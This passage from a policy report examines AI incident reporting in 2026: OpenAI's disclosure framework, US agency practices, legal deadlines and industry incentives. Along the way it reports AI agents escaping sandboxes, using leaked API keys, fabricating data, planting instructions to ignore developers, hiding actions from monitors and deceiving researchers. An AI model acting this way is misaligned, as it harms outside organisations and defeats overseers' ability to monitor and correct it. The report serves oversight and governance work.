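The cases support introducing incident reports and connection checks at the same time, but on different scales. Reports of surprising behaviour should cover the whole company from the first day, because the early signs at OpenAI appeared in different places and were more informative when combined. These reports will include many false alarms, so the form has to be short. The connection checks can start with the evaluation team, where most of the known intrusions began, and then extend to training. Charts of incidents by cause can wait until investigators have had time to revise their first explanations, which took more than a month at Anthropic.

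## Reporting frameworks and official rules in autumn 2026

On 5 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had taken over a German wiki, and on 16 September it published a procedure for deciding when to tell the public about such behaviour. In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Laws in Europe and California already set deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents, but California officials said that even the breach of Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold.

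### From an employee's flag to a public report

Until September OpenAI had published its findings on misalignment irregularly. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that it often waited until it had several cases for one report, or added them to the documentation of a new model. The new procedure works roughly like this:

1. Any employee can flag a case from development, testing or public use. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that the case need not have caused harm or belong to a wider pattern.
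2. Safety and alignment staff establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company.
3. They decide whether to tell the public, and put the case on one of three tracks.
4. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can take the case to senior leaders.
5. If OpenAI publishes, its report describes what happened, any harm, and how the company discovered the case.

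*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) and *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* (Gulf News) describe the tracks.

| Track | Kind of case | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving third parties | None |

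One of the six reports that OpenAI published with the framework describes how a model handled a routine question about earnings figures in a California county. The model could not retrieve the figures, so it searched public code on GitHub for API keys, which are passwords that let one program use another's service. It used an exposed key and tried to use disposable email accounts. When this also failed, it made up the figures and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. An incident log should record both the unauthorised access and the false answer, because fixing one might not fix the other.

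OpenAI discovered this case on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published it 114 days later. It discovered two of the other cases on 9 July and 9 August, 69 and 38 days before publication. If the 12-day deadline had applied from discovery, OpenAI would have had to publish the August case by 25 August. But if the count starts only when reviewers assign a track, a case can wait for weeks without missing a deadline. A company that copies this procedure should start the count when a case is first flagged.

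Publication deadlines also do nothing to speed up discovery. OpenAI did not discover the file upload of October 2025 until the following May.

OpenAI's track for cases that affect outsiders has no deadline. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on this track. OpenAI can publish a first notice before its investigation ends. It has a reason not to set a deadline, since publishing details of a break-in before the victim has repaired its systems could help other attackers. But a private warning to the victim carries little of that risk, so it could have a deadline of a day or two even when publication has none.

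### Who decides what qualifies

OpenAI's technical staff decide which flagged cases the public hears about, as ITPro points out. They have a conflict of interest because a frank report can embarrass the company, which is competing for customers and, as Financial Express mentions, has a stock market listing ahead. Employees can appeal a decision to company leaders, but those leaders have the same conflict.

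Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards existed. OpenAI says it leans towards publishing when it is unsure how much a case matters. It wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

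Chen explained why OpenAI wrote its own criteria, but outsiders still can't tell whether the company applies them evenly. OpenAI could make this easier to judge by publishing how many cases employees flagged, how many went on each track, and how many it decided not to publish and why. Six reports would suggest a very different policy if employees had flagged seven cases than if they had flagged 200.

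In late September, OpenAI also reported that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI did not consider any of these actions breaches. Over the summer, the company had kept quiet about the wiki for similar reasons, so its new threshold for disclosure seems lower.

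OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that the company has expanded its monitoring to all internal deployments in which models use tools. The company also says it believes the responsible way to train frontier models is without live internet access, and that it has its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment. The wider monitoring could by itself raise the number of published cases this winter.

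### Outside evaluators and other developers

Outsiders could check whether the company leaves cases out. In September Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

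Apollo Research, one such evaluator, will have a team of six work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. For this it will have access to the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, so it could notice a serious flag that never became a case.

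OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it, such as an engineer's claim that a manager closed a case too early, only if OpenAI formally confirms the claim or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research may say so. Under these terms, the evaluators are better placed to check the models' behaviour than how managers treated reports of it.

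Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information with one another. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the three categories of information: flaws that could compromise safety or security, attempts to access models without authorisation or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. OpenAI's discovery in May that agents were using a software repository as a message board might have fitted the first category, and other developers could then have checked their own repositories. But the agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, and the institute found the details of its use unclear.

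Developers also differ in the rules they have accepted. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the deadlines for reporting incidents. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all disclosed misalignment incidents months after they happened.

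### A reported backlog of tens of thousands

The published cases may be a tiny fraction of those under review. In September Mother Jones, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors and other safeguards. The figure comes from unnamed sources, who said that most of the results were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm. According to Mother Jones, the companies encourage this behaviour in internal safety tests.

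The number is plausible but hard to interpret without a definition of "incident". Anthropic's offline monitor alone flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, so tens of thousands could be only a few days of flags. The count also depends on the unit. In one of its six September reports, OpenAI described an unreleased model that wrote summaries of its work and inserted instructions in them to ignore the developer's messages. The company found 27 such summaries and published them as one case.

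Reviewing this many cases one at a time would be impractical. If a company has 30,000 cases and a person needs 20 minutes to sort each, the work would take 10,000 hours. Finishing it within 12 business days would require more than 100 full-time reviewers. If staff first grouped the cases into 300 sets of similar behaviour and read five from each, they would need 500 hours, or two and a half weeks for a team of five.

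Grouping cases can hide a severe one. If one case in a group of 100 is severe and the rest are trivial, reading five at random gives only a 5% chance of finding it. The company should therefore have someone read every case in which an agent reached the open internet, other people's systems or the code that trains models. It should also keep a separate list for behaviour that testers provoked on purpose, since those cases are test results and would otherwise far outnumber the spontaneous failures in the count.

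### The October practices

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies use the term "SI control incidents" because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". In July 2025, Wei and Heim still found no agreed definition of an AI incident.

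The new definition distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system itself causes the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which someone attacks a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems. According to the National Law Review, the agencies also give examples outside cybersecurity, such as an agent making unauthorised payments or contacting outsiders without permission.

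The agencies recommend time-stamped logs that are hard to tamper with and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's actions and reasoning. Developers should also keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), copies of the environment, network logs and records of actions that a control rejected. The rejected actions are especially useful because many near misses appear nowhere else. For example, if a permission check stops an agent from deleting a database, a log of completed actions won't include the attempt.

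The agencies also recommend having people verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check them. These checks address a weakness in Anthropic's new monitor, which Claude's written reasoning had misled. A model from another developer might be less likely to make the same mistake, though a persuasive transcript could still mislead it.

Once a developer has met its legal reporting duties, the agencies invite it to share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. They ask what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that developers should also share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

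Before restarting agents after an incident, a developer should:

- rebuild the model, its software and its settings from versions it has verified;
- fix or report any flaw the agents exploited;
- confirm that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown controls all work;
- check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

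Senior leaders should agree to resume only if they find that risk acceptable. Before OpenAI restarted its tests in July, a replay of what responders had seen in late June could have shown that the rebuilt repository still let agents leave messages for one another. It might have missed the agents' new route to the internet, since a replay covers only what agents have already done.

The agencies also warn developers against resuming training in a way that makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. Penalising a model each time a monitor flags it could have this effect. A log entry should therefore record whether the developer used the incident in training, so that a later fall in flags is easier to interpret.

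### Gaps in the practices and NIST's plans

The Mitiga executive argues in TechRadar that the practices neglect victims. By his account, about half of the roughly 30 disclosed cases reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. The practices recommend notifying affected parties but give them little help in preparing. He also wants companies to monitor the identities and access tokens that agents use, because the systems agents log into keep records that the agents didn't write. Mitiga, a security firm, may profit from such monitoring, but an independent record would have helped at Anthropic and OpenAI.

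He also objects that the definition leaves out actions caused by a planted prompt or a deliberately corrupted model. This exclusion is impractical for a company's own log, because staff often won't know the cause when they open an entry. They should log every serious breach by an agent and fill in the cause when the investigation ends. The company can still leave out these attacks when it counts control incidents.

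NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST may also update its guidance on managing logs, but it has set no deadlines for any of these changes. Participants in the workshop that led to these plans wanted investigators to have access to prompts, outputs and records of tool use, but also wanted to protect any sensitive information in them. They also asked for common formats for incident reports, according to ExecutiveGov. Companies that start logging incidents before a common format exists can prepare by recording separately whether the AI system was attacked and whether it caused the harm.

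### The legal deadlines

The laws cover far fewer events than OpenAI's framework or the October practices. The code in the table adds detail to the general duty in the EU's AI Act for the companies that signed the code.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Not clearly covered |
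| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | As above | Not by themselves | Not clearly covered |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident, such as loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Mostly no | Yes, if the event meets the trigger |
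| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Mostly no | Much as in California |

California's law comes closest to covering near misses in its provision on models that deceive their developers to evade controls. The law covers such deception even if nobody is harmed, as long as it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

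These deadlines generally run from when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can meet every deadline and still report long after the incident. If an agent injures someone on 1 March and the developer discovers this on 10 May, a report to California on 25 May is on time, 85 days after the injury. New York's 72 hours will be the shortest ordinary deadline for many events, and a company that operates in all three places would find it simplest to prepare a first notice within that time for any event that might qualify.

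OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company sorts events for legal reporting. Possible incidents reach the company through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, investigate it, and then work out whether any law requires a report. OpenAI also has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. An incident in which an agent steals a password could therefore fall under both of these processes and the September misalignment framework. If each process has its own list, the company could fail to connect two sightings of the same behaviour, as it did in June and July. Giving each incident one entry number across all three processes would prevent this.

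The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published two days after OpenAI's framework, argues that the existing laws are not enough to ensure that developers report such incidents or that others learn from them. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

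1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
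7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The second recommendation would matter most for incidents like those of 2026, because nearly all the known cases came from tests and internal work. The fourth would have helped the moderator of the German wiki, who had no easy way to learn whose agents were filling the site.

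The first is harder to carry out if companies really have tens of thousands of cases. A regulator that received each one separately would soon have the same problem the English hospital system had with reports of falls. It could ask for individual reports of near misses that might have caused serious harm, and for quarterly totals of the rest, with a few examples of each kind. Developers would then decide which near misses were serious, so the regulator would need to inspect a sample of the totals.

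### Candid reports and the courts

If a developer reports a failure frankly, someone suing it may use the report as evidence. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the new official definitions to appear in lawsuits, contracts and insurers' questionnaires. They also expect courts to use the October practices, which are voluntary, to judge whether a company acted reasonably. A developer might then have to explain why it restarted its agents without checking its monitors.

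The lawyers advise companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. In the United States, legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from an opponent in court. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a company can't hide the date an agent reached the internet by putting it in a letter to a lawyer. Privilege also depends on confidentiality, which limits how many engineers can read a privileged review. A company could keep a plain factual log and a technical review for its engineers, with a separate legal memo that covers only questions about liability. The factual log might still be damaging in court, but the engineers need it to prevent a repeat.

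*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggests a safe harbour that would protect developers from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a financial incentive for a voluntary scheme, in which developers would pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they participate in good faith.

A safe harbour would change a company's decision if it made reporting a lapse cheaper than staying silent. Suppose a lapse carries a $1 million penalty, and a company that stays silent has a 10% chance of being caught. Silence costs it $100,000 on average, while reporting costs $1 million. A safe harbour that cut the penalty to $50,000 for prompt reports would make reporting cheaper. Lawmakers could get the same result without leniency by raising the penalty for concealment above $10 million. Better detection alone would not be enough, because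 even certain detection would only make silence cost as much as reporting. But a heavy penalty for concealment could also discourage a company from looking for incidents, because it can't conceal an incident it doesn't know about.

The design of a safe harbour matters as much as the size of the discount. The FAA found its original waiver for pilots too broad and narrowed it in 1979. A safe harbour for AI developers could similarly cover only unintentional lapses that the developer reported within a few days of discovery, with the evidence preserved. It could also reduce fines without limiting claims for damages. Otherwise, a company whose systems an agent had broken into would have to bear its own losses because the developer had reported the incident.

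GovAI recommends a pilot scheme, which makes sense given how little evidence there is on AI developers. The number of reports would be a less clear measure of its success than the time between discovery and report or the share of incidents that the regulator first heard about from the developer rather than from a victim or journalist.

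## Keeping the programme alive under competition

A safe harbour would make it less risky to admit a failure, but a developer still has to pay to find it. The engineers who review flags and the computing power that runs monitors could instead be used to build the next model. Cutting them saves money at once, while the harm may not appear for a year. Even without commercial rivals, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory faded away after a reorganisation and budget pressure.

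### Who pays and who benefits

A company that searches harder for incidents can look worse than one that doesn't. If two developers each have 100 control incidents in a year, and one finds and publishes 60 while the other finds and publishes only 15, customers will probably think the first is more dangerous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that since July OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity broadly and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. A developer that never looked would have known of few organisations to notify.

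Competitors also benefit from the lessons of a disclosed incident without having done the work behind them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face both prompted Anthropic's own search and showed that the company should strengthen the isolated environments themselves.

Delaying a release is expensive because new models bring in most of the revenue. According to Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old earned more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so at that share its newest models earned about $1 billion a week. If a safety programme delayed a release by two weeks and Anthropic lost 5% of its newest models'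 revenue over that time, the delay would cost about $100 million.

Suppose two developers are each considering such a programme, and a company that runs one alone loses the $100 million to its rival. Each programme also prevents incidents that would have cost its owner $60 million and the rival another $60 million, because a scandal at one company hurts both. If both run a programme, neither loses customers. The table gives one company's gain or loss.

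| | Rival runs a programme | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company runs a programme | +$120 million | −$40 million |
| Company doesn't | +$160 million | 0 |

The company is $40 million better off without a programme, whatever the rival does. Yet both would be $120 million better off if both had one than if neither did. This prisoner's dilemma gives each company a reason to want a rule that binds the other.

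The figures are invented. The dilemma also affects some parts of a programme more than others. A form for staff reports costs little and delays nothing. Most of the expense and delay comes from reviewing flags, fixing what the reviewers find and holding back a model in the meantime, so a company under pressure will probably keep its log but stop acting on it.

### Commitments that weakened

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, planned safety drills at least once a year to rehearse fast-moving emergencies. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the drills with continuous testing of its safeguards, which it considered more durable. But continuous testing mostly checks the safeguards, while a drill also checks how people respond to an alarm. In June 2026, a security tool flagged the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, and on-call staff advised that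 the test could continue. Nobody can know whether a drill would have changed that advice, but drills let people practise that kind of decision.

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. There is a reasonable argument for this where the danger is misuse, because OpenAI's refusal to help a criminal prevents less harm if a rival's model already provides the same help. The argument is much weaker for control incidents, because an agent that escapes from OpenAI's test environment does damage of its own, whatever other companies have released.

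In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the unconditional pledge in February 2026 and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This may be right, but it means the commitment does not apply when competition is closest, which is also when staff are most tempted to skip checks.

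Stelling and colleagues find that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards collectively. If three companies may each relax a safeguard to match the least careful of them, one company's lapse can lower the standard at all three. Many of the developers' frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues add that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat from a commitment. A company could record each weakened commitment in its own log, with the name of the person who approved the change.

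### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Written promises became weaker, but both companies slowed some of their work in 2026 without any law requiring it. Much of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

| Company and measure | How long it lasted | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: freeze on changes to training environments, April | About a month | Over; the company repaired the environments it had flagged before using them again |
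| Anthropic: about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, spring | Until each team met set conditions | Most teams had met them by early summer |
| Anthropic: hacking tests of unreleased models, from July | Weeks | Running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, summer | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still paused |
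| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks | Over; the largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

Anthropic moved the 150 engineers in the spring, before it knew of any break-ins, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* mentions them alongside the summer's pauses. Its researchers also rotated into security work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company had about 5,300 employees by late September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the 150 were about 3% of that number.

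The spring effort found problems in Anthropic's training environments, which the company was producing faster than it could check. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as tasks that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. Anthropic also admits that the work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside contractors, where its models broke into other organisations. A temporary surge of engineers tends to fix the risks that managers already have in mind. A logging programme therefore needs some permanent staff to keep looking for other risks after the engineers return to their products.

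*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) covers OpenAI's August pause and reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. These findings were worth an 11-day delay.

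But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was the most visible sacrifice. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's milder explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released a replacement about seven weeks after the cancellation, two days before Anthropic's shares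 began trading. OpenAI could show what the delay achieved by publishing how often each version exceeded its permissions in the same tests.

### Are trust and lawsuits enough?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies already have good reasons to be careful, because people won't use products they don't trust and harm leads to lawsuits. In the invented example above, he would be right if a programme was worth more than $40 million to its owner in added trust and lower legal costs, because each company would then do better with a programme whatever its rival did. The disagreement is largely about the size of these private benefits.

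The pauses support Zuckerberg's view, since no regulator ordered them. Catching a fault early can also save money. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it might have to withdraw or retrain released models "at significant expense". Developers also face legal risk. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm.

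But the word "knowingly" gives a cautious lawyer one more reason to recommend keeping fewer records. Trust is a weak incentive too, because customers can react only to failures they hear about, and the public didn't hear about the German wiki for months.

A careless company also doesn't bear all the consequences of its failures. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

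OpenAI and Anthropic want common rules. According to The Indian Express, Kai Chen of OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed". Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell. An agreement on what counts as an incident should be much easier to defend than one on release dates.

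President Trump, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks reply that AI doesn't need new laws to be safe. They could add that OpenAI and Anthropic can afford compliance staff more easily than small competitors can. Lawmakers could address this by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as California does with some of its requirements. The need to keep customers' trust and the threat of lawsuits are probably adequate safeguards against failures that customers see, such as a chatbot insulting them, but they work badly for an agent that misbehaves inside the company's own systems. Most of the known control incidents from 2026 began during tests or internal work.

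### The White House accord

The US government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to get into computer systems in unintended ways;
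2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they reveal;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees both sets of reports.

The accord carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge and doesn't specify what the auditor must test. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with Trump's June order for a voluntary scheme in which the government would examine models before release. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

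The companies agreed on a timetable at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

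The dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can at least see whether a company has named an auditor, but they are less useful for judging the quality of the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her own firm sells such assessments, but the question is fair, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. An incident log would help, because an auditor could pick 20 entries and check whether the company had fixed each fault, which is much harder to fake than a written policy.

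Some competitors also never signed the accord. Moonshot, the Chinese developer, offers one of its models at half the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A signatory that loses a month to repairs gives up a substantial part of that lead.

### What a stock market listing adds

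Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Dario Amodei's promise that day that the company would not bend "to either business or political pressure" and would take as long as necessary to make its models safe. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. These positions are compatible if Anthropic means that it will delay a particular model it considers unsafe but won't fall behind in general. Investors and staff may still disagree about whether a particular model is unsafe enough to delay.

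According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. This makes it hard for impatient investors to force cuts to a safety programme as long as the founders support it, but it also means investors can't rescue the programme if the founders lose interest.

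The company's bills put more direct pressure on it. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion within 12 months for computing and other commitments, just over four times its third-quarter revenue. It owes most of this whether or not it releases a model on time. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public, so it could survive a long delay.

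Going public also changes what a company has to disclose. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the prospectus has 335 pages in total. Risk disclosures describe what might happen rather than record what did, but US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have a new reason both to want an accurate incident log and to worry about what it contains.

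At a listed company, the log may also become sensitive because of insider trading law. If news of a break-in would move the share price, staff who have read the entry about it can't legally trade the company's shares until the news is public. The company could keep most entries open to all engineers and bar from trading those who read the few serious ones. Employees who own shares also lose money if news of an incident lowers the price, which gives them another reason to stay quiet.

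OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, so for now it faces these pressures mainly from private investors.

### How the nuclear industry dealt with the same problem

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without serious damage, but the lesson hadn't reached Three Mile Island. The accident threatened every American utility with a reactor, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

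INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other utilities, who spend around two weeks watching people work and then help to grade the plant. INPO also collects incident reports from all the plants and circulates the lessons. At a closed annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums, so a bad inspection costs money even if nothing has gone wrong.

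*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes this system and shows its limits at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a harsh letter to the directors of the plant's owner, and the company soon replaced its top executives. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown it would act.

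American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the 1990s than in 1980, but the regulator had also tightened its rules, so the drop can't all be credited to INPO. Both INPO and the regulator missed a serious fault at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

| Part of the nuclear system | What AI developers have in December 2026 |
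|---|---|
| Inspection by peers | No inspections by rivals; METR, Apollo Research and others examine some companies by agreement |
| Pressure among chief executives | Regular meetings under the accord, but no common grades to compare |
| Insurance tied to inspections | No industry-wide insurer that sets premiums this way |
| A regulator that can stop operations | No US agency that licenses frontier developers; the EU can fine them and restrict their models; some legal deadlines for reporting grave incidents |
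| Shared liability | Shared damage to reputation, but no common fund for victims |

Under US law, if a nuclear accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Each utility therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others behave. If an AI developer's agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems, rival developers may suffer from the bad press, but they won't have to pay for the damage.

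Most utilities in 1979 were also regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to run a safer plant, and it could usually recover the cost through its prices. AI developers compete with each other, and OpenAI is unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers spend two weeks watching how it trains models. Reviews by independent evaluators are more realistic. These evaluators also publish some of their findings, whereas INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential to encourage candour.

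The closed meeting of chief executives would be easier to copy, because the accord already brings the companies together. It would need figures that don't make a company look worse for searching hard for incidents, such as the share of staged incidents that each company's monitors caught and how long each company took to tell the people affected. The outside auditors could check these figures before the meeting.

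## A staged programme worked through for an AI developer today

A company needs an incident log before it can bring figures on staged incidents or notification times to such a meeting. Suppose an AI developer with 600 staff decides in December 2026 to build one. It trains its own models, tests them as agents, uses them for its own engineering and sells access to customers. The company and all its figures are invented, and its thresholds are judgements that a real developer would need to adjust.

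### What the published guides offer

A safety lead will find plenty of guidance but no tested schedule. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) collected more than 1,200 resources on using AI responsibly. They note that there is no single agreed process for putting general recommendations into practice, and advise organisations to use their existing processes where possible.

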